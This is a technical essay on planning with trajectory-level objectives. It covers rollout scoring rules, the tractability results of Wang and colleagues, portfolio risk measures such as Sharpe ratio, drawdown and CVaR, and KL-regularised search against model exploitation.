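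The rule also has obvious faults. A block that flies through its target position scores as well as one that lands there and stays. To reduce this problem, Sancaktar and colleagues ignore the first step of each plan, which they admit is not robust but found to work in practice. They also warn that scoring by the best step can favor states that a faulty model wrongly predicts. For simulated walking robots, they went back to using the sum.

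With learned models, the advantage was much smaller. A version that scored each simulated sequence by its best step stacked three blocks in 40% of attempts, against 26% for one that used the sum, but the version that used the sum did slightly better on throwing and flipping. Results varied by more than ten percentage points between training runs, so even the difference in stacking may be partly luck. The two versions also used different scoring rules while they played, so their models learned from different data.

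Hu and Xu ran a more controlled comparison with learned models. Their agents saw only camera images and had to reach goals in mazes and in tasks with cubes, puzzles and household objects. For each set of tasks, they kept the trained model and the planner's settings fixed and changed only the score. All three scores use predicted values, not raw rewards. The agent receives −1 for every step before it reaches the goal, so at γ = 0.99 a state 10 steps from the goal has a value of about −9.6, and one 50 steps away has a value of about −39.5.

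The return-based score is the change in value over the plan plus the rewards along the way:

r1 + γ r2 + ... + γ^(H−1) rH + γ^H V(last state) − V(present state).

In this setting, all candidate plans start from the same state, have the same length and collect −1 per step, so the return-based score ranks them by the predicted value of their final state. The alternatives were a weighted average of the values along the way and the highest value at any step. Suppose one plan passes through values of −30, −20 and −28, and another through −34, −29 and −24. The first plan comes close to the goal and then moves away. It ranks higher on both the average and the highest value, but the return-based score ranks the second plan higher.

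| Tasks | Lead of the return-based score over the better alternative |
|---|---|
| Mazes | 7.7 percentage points |
| Cubes | 2.0 |
| Household scene | 6.0 |
| Puzzles | 3.3 |

Hu and Xu also have a theoretical reason for preferring the return-based score. It equals the ordinary discounted return over the planning horizon, plus a terminal value and minus a constant, so a planner that maximises it pursues the standard objective. Plain rewards would not have worked here, because all plans that fail to reach the goal within the horizon earn the same reward. Scoring plans by their highest value instead can let a single overestimate anywhere along the rollout decide the choice.

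The leads are modest, and the tuning may have contributed to them. Hu and Xu chose the planner's settings for each set of tasks by success rate. They probably did so with the planner using the return-based score, in which case the other two scores were tested on settings tuned for it.

Scoring by the best moment won easily in one experiment and lost in the other. One likely reason is the quality of the model, since a perfect simulator produces no falsely high scores for the planner to exploit. Another likely reason is that value estimates already account for future rewards. A block's reward may fall while the arm lifts it, but a good estimate of the remaining distance to the goal should improve during the same movement, so the planner has less of a dip to overlook. Neither experiment tested a preference other than reaching a goal, such as avoiding bad days.

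### How the number of plans grows

Being able to score any plan is of limited use if there are too many to score. With four actions and 20 steps, there are 4^20 sequences, or about 10^12. A computer that simulated a million of them per second would need nearly 13 days to choose one action.

When the objective is a plain sum of rewards, different sequences can share their later calculations. Suppose two routes lead to the same state after ten steps, one with a total reward of 30 and the other with 25. Whatever the agent does next, the first route's total stays 5 higher, so the planner can discard the second route without scoring its million or so continuations.

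With other scores, the planner can't always discard a route safely. Let f be the sum of the rewards minus the gap between the largest and smallest. The route that has earned 30 had rewards ranging from 0 to 6, and the one that has earned 25 received 2.5 every time. If ten more rewards of 2.5 follow on each, the steady route wins by 50 to 49. If the same later rewards follow on each and include both a 0 and a 6, the gap is the same on both routes, and the route that had earned 30 wins by 5. The planner must therefore keep both routes until it has simulated the later rewards.

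In this case it would be enough to store the running total and the largest and smallest rewards. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how to build such short summaries for scores that combine sums, products, maxima and minima. But an arbitrary f may depend on every detail of the past, in which case no two routes can share a summary.

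With arbitrary scores, a planner also loses the bounds on later rewards that Bartlett and colleagues rely on, so it can't use them to abandon a sequence halfway. If the score is the lowest reward in the sequence, a planner can still stop some sequences early. That score can't rise as the sequence gets longer, so the planner can drop any sequence with a reward lower than the lowest in a complete plan. But under an arbitrary f, a sequence that starts terribly might still get the highest score because of its final reward.

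### When general scores stay manageable

In *Planning with General Objective Functions*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2020) study objectives that are more general than sums of rewards but not arbitrary. They prove that efficient planning is possible for a large class of functions f(r1, ..., rH), including the lowest reward, if the environment is deterministic and f meets three conditions. The paper's published NeurIPS peer reviews (2020) describe these conditions in less technical terms.

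| Condition | Meaning | A score that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | The order of the rewards makes no difference | A discounted sum with γ below 1 |
| Approximate homogeneity | Multiplying each reward by a factor close to 1 changes the score only slightly | A bonus for a total of at least 10, which a total of 9.99 misses |
| Insensitivity to small entries | Replacing tiny rewards with zero changes the score only slightly | The number of days with any profit at all |

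The second and third conditions let the planner set tiny rewards to zero and round the others to the nearest of a limited number of levels, and the score will still be nearly right. Because of symmetry, the planner then only has to count how many rewards fall on each level. With three levels, 20 rewards can form 3^20 different sequences, about 3.5 billion, but only 231 different sets of counts.

The algorithm works through the task one step at a time and records which counts the agent could have collected by the time it reaches each state. At the end, it calculates f for every possible set of counts, picks the best and traces back the actions that produced it. This is dynamic programming again, with the counts added to the state. For a fixed degree of rounding, the work grows polynomially with the horizon H, not exponentially.

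Wang and colleagues also prove that removing any one of the conditions makes the problem intractable in the worst case. To see why symmetry matters, suppose the agent can choose a reward of 0 or 1 at each of 20 steps, and f is 1 for one unknown sequence and 0 for every other. A planner that can only evaluate f on one sequence at a time may have to try all 1,048,576. If f were symmetric, the order of rewards would make no difference, and the planner would have at most 21 totals to check.

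The proof concerns whole families of scores. It rules out a single efficient method that works for every f a designer might write down, but individual scores outside the three conditions can still be easy to optimise. The discounted sum, for example, is the easiest objective in the field because of its special structure, even though it breaks symmetry. The result seriously limits the more ambitious versions of the case for rollouts, though few people want a score that resembles a combination lock.

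An algorithm that is efficient in theory may also be far from practical. One NeurIPS reviewer calculated that, with 20 steps and fairly fine rounding, the algorithm's bound allows up to 20^85 evaluations of f. With four actions, a deterministic environment has only about 10^12 sequences, so the bound is very loose here and doesn't guarantee an improvement over trying them all. The reviewers also regretted the lack of experiments and the restriction to deterministic environments, which excludes even the two-state workshop. When chance plays a part, a plan leads to many possible sets of rewards instead of one, which the method cannot handle.

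Other kinds of structure can also help, such as diminishing returns, as when a drone's second photograph of a building adds less than its first. *Planning with Submodular Objective Functions* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies planning with objectives of this kind.

### What sampling planners give up

The cross-entropy method tries only a few hundred of the 10^12 possible sequences, so it can accept any f. Like any sampling planner, it only identifies the highest-scoring candidate among those it tried, and therefore can't guarantee that its plan is the best or even close. The method of Wang and colleagues does guarantee a result within a chosen margin of the best possible score.

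How well random sampling works depends on how rare good plans are. At any horizon, 384 random candidates have a 98% chance of including at least one of the top 1% of plans. In many tasks, such a plan is good enough. But the top 1% of 10^12 sequences contains 10 billion sequences, and the best may be far better than the rest. With the combination lock, 384 guesses have about a 0.04% chance of success. Refitting does not help there, because a nearly correct order scores no better than a completely wrong one.

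Some sensible objectives, such as maximizing the lowest reward, create the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If today's reward will be −5 whatever the agent does, and nothing later is worse, every plan has a lowest reward of −5, so the planner cannot rank one elite above another. Adding a thousandth of the sum of the rewards to the score breaks such ties but slightly changes the objective.

Planners can also get stuck. In one version of their experiment, Sancaktar and colleagues rewarded the robot only for regular arrangements. The robot often laid the blocks out in an evenly spaced line and then left them untouched for the rest of the episode. A stack would have scored higher, but the robot usually found no better arrangement within its planning horizon of 20 steps.

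Another test used a perfect model and measured regularity in all three dimensions. A vertical stack and a line on the ground then had equal scores, but the planner found only patterns on the ground, because stacking does not begin to improve the score until several blocks are in the stack. Leaving height out of the measure made a stack of all six blocks the best possible arrangement, and the planner then built stacks. The program would have accepted either objective, but the designers had to choose one that the search could make progress on.

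Randomness adds to the computation because each candidate plan needs many rollouts. If a plan has a 1% risk of disaster, 20 rollouts will miss the disaster 82% of the time. The planner keeps the candidates with the highest scores, so it tends to favour risky plans whose rollouts happened to miss the disaster. Someone who chooses the lowest reward as an objective probably cares about rare disasters, and may need hundreds of rollouts per plan to detect them. The block-stacking planner avoided these extra rollouts by assuming a deterministic model.

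More computation usually helps, but only up to a point when the model is imperfect. Hu and Xu found that success generally rose as their planner searched for more rounds. On some tasks, however, success peaked and then declined while the predicted score kept rising. They take this as a sign that the search had begun to exploit errors in the model and the value estimates.

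## Preferring smooth returns: the portfolio manager's problem

Fund managers often want steady gains as well as large ones, because clients who lose money may leave before the fund recovers. *CAST* (Peng, Khushi and Poon, 2026), a paper on automated trading, describes the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which gained 20% in 1994, 43% in 1995 and 41% in 1996, then collapsed after heavy losses during the Russian debt crisis. A manager who wants to avoid such a collapse cares about the whole reward trajectory, so investment is a natural test of how much planners gain from being able to score trajectories with any objective.

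In finance, "return" usually means the percentage gain over one period. In these examples, each month's gain is a reward, and the return is still the sum of the rewards.

### Why no discount factor favours the steady fund

Suppose one fund pays 2 every month and another alternates between gaining 10 and losing 6.

| Fund | Monthly gains | Plain sum | Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 6.9 |
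| Volatile, gains first | 10, −6, 10, −6 | 8 | 8.3 |
| Volatile, losses first | −6, 10, −6, 10 | 8 | 5.4 |

The discounted sum puts the steady fund between two funds that are equally rough. Changing γ doesn't help. Subtracting the steady fund's discounted sum from that of the fund with early gains leaves

8 − 8γ + 8γ² − 8γ³ = 8(1 − γ)(1 + γ²),

which is positive for every γ below 1. If the losses come first, the difference has the same size and the opposite sign. At γ = 1, all three funds tie.

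This happens because a reward's weight depends only on its month. A loss of 6 in March lowers the sum by the same amount whether February had a gain of 10 or a loss. An agent that maximises the discounted sum therefore moves gains earlier and losses later where it can, and any smoothing of its income is incidental.

### Smooth paths and certain totals

Like steadiness, smoothness can mean little variation within a path or across futures. Two more funds show which kind each common risk measure rewards. Over four months, Fund X returns either 4 every month or 0 every month, depending on a single coin toss. Fund Y is certain to return 10, −6, 10 and −6. X's returns are the same every month in either future, but their total could be 16 or 0. Y's returns vary widely from month to month, but always total 8.

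| Measure | Definition | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | Average return over all futures | 8 | 8 |
| Volatility within a path | Standard deviation of one path's monthly gains around that path's own average | 0 | 8 |
| Sharpe ratio of a path | Average monthly gain divided by the volatility within the path | Undefined | 0.25 |
| Maximum drawdown | Largest fall in wealth from an earlier peak, as a share of that peak (starting wealth 100) | 0% | 5.5% |
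| Variance across futures | Variance of the total over all futures | 64 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst half | Average total over the worst 50% of futures | 0 | 8 |
| Exponential utility | (1/λ) log E[e^(λG)], with G the total and λ = −0.1 | 5.1 | 8 |

Volatility within a path, the Sharpe ratio and maximum drawdown are trajectory scores, and X does better on volatility and drawdown. Variance across futures and conditional value at risk (CVaR) are distribution scores, and Y does better on both. Y also does better under exponential utility. A planner can use any of these measures, but a manager who asks for "low risk" without saying which kind could get either fund.

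A measure's name may not show whether it applies to monthly gains or to totals across futures. CVaR favours X when applied to months instead of totals, because the worst half of Y's monthly gains averages −6, against 0 for X. The Sharpe ratio can also be computed by dividing the mean of the total by its standard deviation across futures. This version is 1 for X and grows without limit as the total becomes certain, as Y's is.

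The usual Sharpe ratio first subtracts what a safe investment would have earned, a step the table omits. The ratio is undefined for a perfectly smooth path, because the volatility is zero, and it can fall when a fund earns more. Monthly gains of 2, 2, 2, 3 have a ratio of 5.2, while gains of 2, 2, 2, 10 have a ratio of only 1.2, although the second fund does at least as well every month.

Drawdown avoids this fault because a gain in the final month cannot increase it. *On Control of Drawdown* (2026) defines drawdown as the decline of wealth from its running maximum, so it depends on the order of the rewards. Fund Y takes wealth from 100 to 110, 104, 114 and 108, and its worst fall is 6 from a peak of 110, or about 5.5%. If the same four rewards arrive as 10, 10, −6, −6, the total and the volatility are unchanged, but wealth peaks at 120 and falls to 108, a drawdown of 10%. Maximum drawdown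 therefore does not satisfy the symmetry condition that Wang and colleagues' efficient planning method relies on.

Exponential utility expresses the value of a gamble as the certain amount that would be equally good. A negative λ makes the agent avoid risk, and the closer λ is to zero, the closer the result is to the plain mean. For fund X,

(1/−0.1) × log(½e^(−1.6) + ½e^0) ≈ 5.1,

so an agent with this preference would swap the coin toss for a certain 5.1. This measure works unusually well with dynamic programming. Since e^(λ(a+b)) = e^(λa) × e^(λb), the rewards an agent has already received multiply the exponentials of all its possible futures by the same positive number. They cannot change which future is best, and the agent does not need to remember them.

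Koenig, Muise and Sanner point out in *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs* that exponential utilities are the only non-linear utilities of the total with this property. The drawback, they explain, is that an agent with exponential utility has the same attitude to a gamble whether it is rich or poor, while most cautious people take more risks as they become wealthier.

### What ordinary rewards can express

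A supporter of fixed sums can reply by changing the rewards, as with the square roots earlier. If the reward for a monthly gain r is u(r) = 10(1 − e^(−r/10)), losses count for more than gains of the same size. A gain of 10 is worth 6.3 and a loss of 6 is worth −8.2. The rewards add up to 7.3 for the steady fund, 6.6 on average for X, and −3.8 for Y. The steady fund now comes first, and the objective is still an ordinary sum.

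The reply works only for some preferences. Koenig and colleagues stress that a sum of utilities is not the same as the utility of a sum. Applying u once to the four-month total gives 5.5 for both the steady fund and Y, and 4.0 on average for X, which reverses the ranking of X and Y obtained by applying u to each month's reward. Reshaping monthly rewards therefore suits a manager who wants to avoid bad months, but one who wants to avoid a bad final result has to reshape the total.

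Rewards can also express log wealth. If each month's percentage gain is g, final wealth is the starting wealth multiplied by all the factors (1 + g). Its logarithm is the starting logarithm plus the sum of log(1 + g), so a designer can use log(1 + g) as the reward and set γ = 1. If the funds' gains are percentages that compound, four gains of 2% turn 100 into 108.2, while +10%, −6%, +10%, −6% turn it into 106.9, so the steady fund has the higher log wealth. But an investor who maximises log wealth cares about volatility only because it slows growth, and would be indifferent between two funds that finish with exactly the same wealth, however much one fluctuated along the way.

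A penalty around a fixed target is also an ordinary sum. With a target of 2 a month, the reward could be

r − 0.05(r − 2)².

The steady fund scores 8, X scores 7.2 on average and Y scores −4.8. Only X's score is questionable, because X loses 0.8 even though its gains never vary within a path. It loses this amount because its gains are either 4 throughout a path or 0 throughout, never 2.

Measuring each path against its own average would remove that penalty. The sum of squared deviations is then

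(r1² + r2² + ... + rH²) − (r1 + r2 + ... + rH)²/H.

The squared sum on the right contains products such as r1 × r3, so the effect of March's gain depends on January's. No reward based only on the current state and action can reproduce this, unless the state includes a record of past rewards. For fund Y, the calculation is 272 − 16 = 256, or 64 per month.

Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, chose something in between. They measure every reward against J, the average reward per step of the policy as a whole, and call the average of (r − J)² the reward volatility. If J stays fixed, the expected sum of future deviations D satisfies an ordinary Bellman equation,

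D(s) = E[(r − J)² + γD(s′)],

and an agent can learn it alongside the usual values. It has to estimate J again whenever the policy changes.

With equally weighted months, J is 2 for both funds, and the reward volatility is 4 for X and 64 for Y. In general, reward volatility is the average variance within paths plus the variance of the path averages. X's volatility comes entirely from differences between path averages, and Y's entirely from variance within paths. The measure therefore captures both meanings of smoothness, but it counts Y's monthly swings far more heavily than X's uncertain total.

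Bisi and colleagues prove that the variance of the discounted return is at most the reward volatility divided by (1 − γ)². For four equally weighted months, the corresponding limit is 16 times the reward volatility. X has a variance of 64, equal to its limit, while Y has a variance of zero and a limit of 1,024. Reducing reward volatility therefore also limits the variance of the total, but a plan chosen for low variance in the total may still have rewards that vary widely from month to month.

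*An Alternative to Variance* (2023) objects that reward volatility is usually above zero even when the policy, the environment and the rewards are all deterministic. Adding a constant to the reward at a single step can then change the preferred policy, though it adds no uncertainty to the total. *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports the opposite view, that this per-step measure captures short-term risk better and usually produces smoother trajectories. Someone who judges a fund once, at the end of the year, has reason to accept the objection, but a trading desk that reports its profit every day does not, because it wants to avoid daily swings.

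A fixed sum of rewards can account for bad months, slow growth and deviations from a target. Smoothness around a path's own average, the Sharpe ratio and drawdown require more than a reward for each state and action. Whether the extra precision is worthwhile is an empirical question.

### A better Sharpe ratio that did not last

*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* contains the most direct test. It trains a trading agent on the exact Sharpe ratio by giving the agent a short memory of past gains. Earlier trading agents usually maximised the differential Sharpe ratio, which gives each day a reward that approximates its effect on the Sharpe ratio.

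The agents divided their money each day among 11 indices that cover sectors of the S&P 500, a list of large American companies. The data ran from 2006 to 2021. In each round, the researchers trained five agents on five years of data, compared them on the following year, and tested the best one on the year after that. They then moved all three periods forward by a year, for ten rounds in all, and repeated the procedure with five sets of agents. Both kinds of agent used PPO, a popular algorithm that improves a policy in small steps.

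| Average Sharpe ratio | Trained on the approximation | Trained on the exact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Training years | 10.51 ± 1.65 | 13.33 ± 1.14 |
| Selection years | 1.43 ± 0.18 | 1.35 ± 0.15 |
| Test years | 0.53 ± 0.26 | 0.51 ± 0.09 |

The exact objective gave a clear advantage in the years the agents trained on, but none afterwards. Both kinds of agent lost about 95% of their score between training and testing. The researchers blame overfitting, meaning the agents learned details of particular years that did not recur. They expect the exact ratio to help once agents can train in realistic market simulators, but the experiment does not test that.

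The training settings came from earlier work that had tuned them for the approximation, which slightly favours it in the comparison. Better settings might help the exact version, but they would have to close a very large gap between training and testing.

These agents trained a policy and did not plan, so the result does not directly test rollouts, but it suggests a risk for planners too. A model learned from the same five years would probably repeat the same accidental patterns, and a planner would find portfolios that exploit them. These agents were limited by poor knowledge of future markets, which a more faithful score does not improve.

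### Scenario rollouts on 31 groups of assets

A more recent study, *Portfolio Reinforcement Learning with Scenario-Context Rollout* (Bendatu and Lu, 2026), had better results in its test years. It trained agents on several possible outcomes for the next day instead of only the one in the historical record. For each day, the program finds earlier days with similar economic conditions and uses them to generate plausible gains and losses for all the assets together. The agent's reward is its portfolio's average result across these scenarios, minus a penalty for bad outcomes and another for costs such as those from frequent trading. The program also shrinks the simulated gains in periods of economic stress, which discourages large bets.

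This caused a problem for bootstrapping. The reward came from simulated days, but the next state came from the historical record, so the value estimates mixed two different futures. To fix this, Bendatu and Lu worked out which state the average scenario would have led to, and blended that state's estimated value with the real next state's.

The experiments used American shares and exchange-traded funds (ETFs), with data from 2009–2017 for training, 2018–2019 for validation and 2020–2023 for testing. The assets were divided into 31 groups of roughly 10 to 20 each. Ten groups held highly volatile shares, ten held low-volatility shares, ten came from the wider market, and one held broad market and sector ETFs.

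Four of the six baselines were classical rules: invest equal amounts in every asset, trade off mean and variance, invest less in more volatile assets, or choose the portfolio with the lowest estimated variance. The other two were PPO agents, one trained on history alone and the other with one-day scenarios drawn at random from recent history. The table gives median results for the new method and for the best baseline on each measure.

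| Assets | Sharpe ratio, new method | Sharpe ratio, best baseline | Maximum drawdown, new method | Maximum drawdown, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatile shares | 0.78 | 0.63 | 24% | 41% |
| Calm shares | 0.64 | 0.11 | 16% | 28% |
| Wider market | 0.90 | 0.47 | 17% | 33% |
| Broad ETFs | 1.00 | 0.57 | 18% | 34% |

The reductions in drawdown are large and appear in all four categories. But the 31 groups share the same country and the same four years, including the crash of March 2020, so they are not independent tests. Among volatile shares, the new method reduced the worst fall but gave up proportionally more growth. Its Calmar ratio there, which compares growth with maximum drawdown, was 0.70, versus 0.91 for holding equal amounts of everything and 1.13 for PPO trained on history.

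Bendatu and Lu also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Replacing historical rewards with scenario rewards cut the median drawdown from 38% to 18% and daily trading from 23% of the portfolio to 0.5%. The later additions left the drawdown at 18% and mainly improved the Sharpe ratio, which rose from 0.51 to 0.81.

The case for blending value estimates is weaker. An equal mixture gave the best Sharpe ratio in every category. Among volatile shares, however, mixtures with a quarter and three-quarters simulated value gave 0.53 and 0.52, both worse than the 0.62 from PPO trained on history alone, while using no simulated value gave 0.74. A useful compromise between two sources of error should not produce such jumps, so some of the advantage in that category may be luck.

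The study's results support the reply from reward design that a well-chosen daily penalty can smooth returns even when the objective does not score the whole reward trajectory. They are not evidence for scoring whole trajectories, because the agents maximise a discounted sum of daily rewards and the scenarios reach only one day ahead. Bendatu and Lu say they discount to keep bootstrapping stable. They use the Sharpe ratio and drawdown only to judge the finished policy, which does no search when it acts.

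### Early planners with a risk measure

Two older systems put a risk measure into planning, though neither was used for trading. *RAPTOR* (Patton, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2021) used exponential utility in three simulated tasks: steering past a zone of unpredictable movement, keeping five reservoirs within safe levels, and heating five rooms. The program has a differentiable model of each task, and it draws the random disturbances in advance and holds them fixed, so each rollout's total reward is a smooth function of the actions. It can then improve the plan by following the gradient of the utility, whereas the cross-entropy method would have to sample plans and select the best ones.

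One version tested optimises a fixed list of 20 actions from the starting state and follows it to the end without replanning. The other trains a neural network that reacts to each new state. Neither is model-predictive control. In the steering task, the reactive agent that ignored risk went straight through the dangerous zone and had the highest average return. The risk-aware agents went around the zone, and their returns varied much less. Their returns also varied less in the other two tasks.

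The exact exponential can become too large or too small for a computer to handle, so Patton and colleagues mostly used an approximation,

mean + (λ/2) × variance.

For fund X at λ = −0.1, the approximation gives 4.8, close to the exact 5.1. But at λ = −1 it gives −24, while the exact value is 0.7 and the fund's total can never be below 0. Patton and colleagues had to keep λ between −0.001 and zero with the exact formula, but one of their settings with the approximation was −1,000, which makes the objective the mean minus 500 times the variance. That may be a reasonable objective for an agent, but it is no longer close to exponential utility.

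In the reservoir and heating tasks, the agents that avoided risk also had higher average returns. Patton and colleagues explain that staying within safe limits avoids large penalties. That can't be the whole explanation, because an agent that successfully maximised average return would have found the same behaviour. The variance penalty probably also made a good plan easier to find, much as discounting and scoring by the best step did in the Hopper and block-stacking experiments. Patton and colleagues warn against applying the method to financial portfolios, where the dynamics are hard to model and investors may define risk differently.

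Elbaz, Novik and Salzman (2022), in *Wall Street Tree Search*, borrowed their mathematics from investment to control simulated walking robots. Their planner really does decide as it goes, replanning after each action. A neural network trained on recorded behaviour predicts how each partial plan might continue, and the planner treats the partial plans as assets. The money it invests is its limited computing time. Using Harry Markowitz's portfolio theory from 1952, it chooses shares w that maximise

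Σ wμ − (δ/2) Σ w²σ²,

where μ is a plan's predicted return, σ² its uncertainty and δ the degree of caution. Suppose one plan has a predicted return of 10 with variance 4, and another has 9 with variance 1. At δ = 1, the planner gives 40% of its effort to the first and 60% to the second. At δ = 0, everything goes to the first.

Elbaz and colleagues kept the trained network and replaced only the search. They tested three robots with three sets of recordings each. In seven of the nine cases, the new search had a higher average score and less variation between runs than the ordinary one. Averaged over all nine cases, the new search scored 81.6 and the ordinary one 79.6, a modest gain. The new search also had an extra setting, δ, which ranged from 0.1 to 2 across tasks.

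The variance in this planner mainly reflects the network's uncertainty about unfamiliar actions. Low variance means that the network predicts a plan's return with little uncertainty, but the robot's rewards may still vary from step to step. Elbaz and colleagues also concede that variance penalises unexpectedly good results along with bad ones.

### Planners that manage money

Some financial planners choose their trades at decision time. *Dynamic Weight Optimization for Double Linear Policy* (2026) maximises predicted wealth at the end of the horizon minus a multiple of its variance, and limits how much the trader may invest. *Integrated Prediction and Multi-period Portfolio Optimization* (2025) also plans with a mean-variance objective on a rolling horizon, and includes trading costs. It trains its forecasts on the quality of the resulting decisions. Both objectives penalise variance across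 possible futures, so they need not penalise an uneven path to a certain total. These planners may also depart from their earlier plans when they replan, which *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls time inconsistency.

*Multi-Agent Regime-Conditioned Diffusion (MARCD) for CVaR-Constrained Portfolio Decisions* (2025) uses CVaR instead. A generative model produces market scenarios with special attention to severe losses, and an optimiser uses them to choose a new portfolio each month. Between 2020 and 2025, the method reduced maximum drawdown by 34.1% with a similar Sharpe ratio. The test covered only ten ETFs and one period, and CVaR estimates depend on the few scenarios in the tail. The optimiser also did not score drawdown along simulated paths. The paper leaves multi-step scenarios with a drawdown objective to future work.

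Peng and colleagues come closest to claiming that planning with rollouts allows any objective. They describe the objective of model-predictive control as "freely specifiable" and therefore well suited to controlling drawdown. Every day, their system forecasts a price path for each share and replans its trades. But its objective is predicted profit minus a penalty for trading when the forecast is uncertain, with no term for drawdown. They still report substantially lower maximum drawdown than competing methods across four stock markets and a 15-year test, which suggests that caution about forecasts can reduce drawdown indirectly.

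A manager with a strict drawdown limit may not need to search over simulated paths. *On Control of Drawdown* studies rules that keep within the limit on every path the model allows, and maximises expected final wealth among them. Under these rules, the amount at risk is proportional to a cushion, which is current wealth minus a floor that rises with the highest wealth so far. If the limit is 10% and wealth has peaked at 120, the floor is 108. At a wealth of 114 the cushion is 6, and at 109 it is 1, so the manager would risk only a sixth as much. The rule depends on the path only through current wealth and its peak.

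## Keeping plans close to known behaviour

When Hu and Xu let their planner search for longer, it succeeded less often on some tasks while the predicted score kept rising. This is model exploitation, where the planner chooses a plan because the model wrongly predicts that it will do well. The usual remedy is behaviour regularisation, which penalises plans that depart from a reference behaviour, such as that of the human operators in the training data. The penalty works with any trajectory score, but it also limits the planner's ability to pursue new objectives.

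### How a search finds the model's mistakes

Suppose a planner compares 384 candidate plans that are each worth 5, and the model's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest predicted score will be about 8. This overestimate is harmless because every plan is equally good.

Now suppose a tenth of the candidates are unfamiliar plans with a true value of 0. The model had little training data like them, so its errors on them are four times as large. The highest predicted score will be about 8.5 among the unfamiliar plans and 7.9 among the familiar ones. The planner will choose a worthless plan more than half the time, and more often still if it tries more candidates.

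Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) write in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* that the plans powerful optimisers find in learned models often resemble adversarial examples, inputs that fool a neural network. They say this is partly why researchers tend to use simple methods such as the cross-entropy method. A weaker search finds fewer plans that exploit the model's errors, though it also finds fewer good plans.

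### The penalty and the plans it favours

Suppose that each plan always has the same result, so that it has a single score S. Let μ(plan) be the probability that the reference policy would act out that plan, and p(plan) the probability that the agent chooses it. The agent maximises

Σ p S − β Σ p log(p/μ),

where the sums run over all plans. The first term is the average score. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if p equals μ and grows as p shifts towards plans that are rare under μ. The number β sets the price of departing from the reference.

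To find the best p, define

p\* = μ exp(S/β) / Z,

where Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives S = β log(p\*/μ) + β log Z. Substituting this for S turns the objective into

β log Z − β Σ p log(p/p\*).

The first term does not depend on p. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between p and p\*, which is never negative and is zero only if the two are equal. The best choice is therefore p = p\*, so the agent should weight each plan by μ(plan) × exp(score/β).

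If a familiar plan has a reference probability of 0.9 and a predicted score of 5, and an odd one has a probability of 0.001 and a predicted score of 9, their weights at β = 1 are 0.9 × e⁵ ≈ 134 and 0.001 × e⁹ ≈ 8. The familiar plan therefore gets about 94% of their combined weight. At β = 0.5, the odd plan gets about 77%, which is an improvement only if its predicted score is accurate.

| β | Weight of odd plan | Average result if it is really worth 9 | Average result if it is really worth −10 |
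|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 77% | 8.1 | −6.5 |

The derivation holds however S combines the rewards, whether as a discounted sum, the lowest reward or a drawdown. But β is in the same units as the score, so changing the objective usually means changing β too. Two plans' sums over 30 steps may differ by dozens of points while their lowest rewards differ by one or two, so a β that suits the sum would give an objective based on the lowest reward almost no influence.

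The penalty can also be used with a fixed sum of rewards. The probability of a plan is the product of the probabilities of its actions, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per step. Ordinary reinforcement learning can include each term in the reward for that step.

### Penalties, restricted sampling and weighted search

A planner that has to commit to one plan can add an explicit penalty by ranking candidates on S + β log μ(plan). In the example, the familiar plan scores 4.9 and the odd one 2.1 at β = 1, but at β = 0.5 the odd plan ranks first, with 5.5 against 4.9. Adding the penalty to the cross-entropy method takes one line of code. However, the planner needs a numerical estimate of μ for every candidate, and that estimate may be poor for strange plans. The planner can also waste most of its candidates on plans that the penalty then rejects.

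Another way is to draw candidates only from a learned model of the reference behaviour and pick the one with the highest score. This requires no estimate of μ, but the strength of the restriction depends on the number of candidates. The odd plan has a 10% chance of appearing at least once among 100 candidates and a 63% chance among 1,000. If it appears, the score does not penalise it for being unusual. Using a faster computer to draw more candidates therefore has much the same effect as lowering β.

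KL-regularised search draws candidates from the reference and weights them by exp(score/β). The weighted distribution approaches p\* as the number of candidates grows. The technique has uses besides avoiding model errors. piKL, a search method from work on the board game Diplomacy, penalises departures from a policy that imitates human players. A program can implement the rules of a board game exactly, so piKL uses the penalty to find strong moves that still fit how people play.

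### Learning to plan from records

The danger is greatest when an agent has only records to learn from, because it can't try a surprising plan and correct its model afterwards. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold (2020) addressed this case in *Model-Based Offline Planning* with a planner called MBOP. From the records, MBOP learns a model of the environment, a clone of the recorded behaviour, and an estimate of the return over a fixed number of further steps. To build a candidate plan, it takes an action suggested by the clone, adds a little random noise, and uses the model to predict the result. It repeats this up to the horizon, where it adds the estimated later return.

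The planner then averages the candidates' actions, weighting each candidate by exp(κ × return). Apart from the averaging, this is the formula above with κ = 1/β. Averaging gives smooth movements but can produce a bad plan when there are two distinct good ones. If half the weight is on passing a post on the left and half on passing it on the right, the averaged plan leads into the post.

On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, MBOP had an average return of 12,851 with records from a mixture of expert and mediocre policies. The clone alone had 11,013, and the planner without the clone had −334. The last result is not clear evidence of model exploitation, because the planner without the clone drew its actions from a bell curve with the same small spread that the full version used for its noise. It may never have tried the large movements that running requires.

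A four-legged robot gives better evidence, because Argenson and Dulac-Arnold tuned the two versions separately there.

| Recorded steps | Clone alone | Planner without clone | Planner with clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 796 | 562 | 974 |
| 25,000 | 967 | 867 | 984 |
| 500,000 | 973 | 994 | 995 |

The clone made a large difference when records were scarce and almost none when they were plentiful. This is consistent with the clone mainly keeping the planner away from situations the model has not learned.

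The clone's usefulness depends on the behaviour it copies. With records of random actions on Walker2d, another simulated runner, the planner scored slightly higher without the clone, at 485 against 371, though both results varied widely. MBOP was also weak on records from many different policies, which Argenson and Dulac-Arnold attribute to its reliance on the clone.

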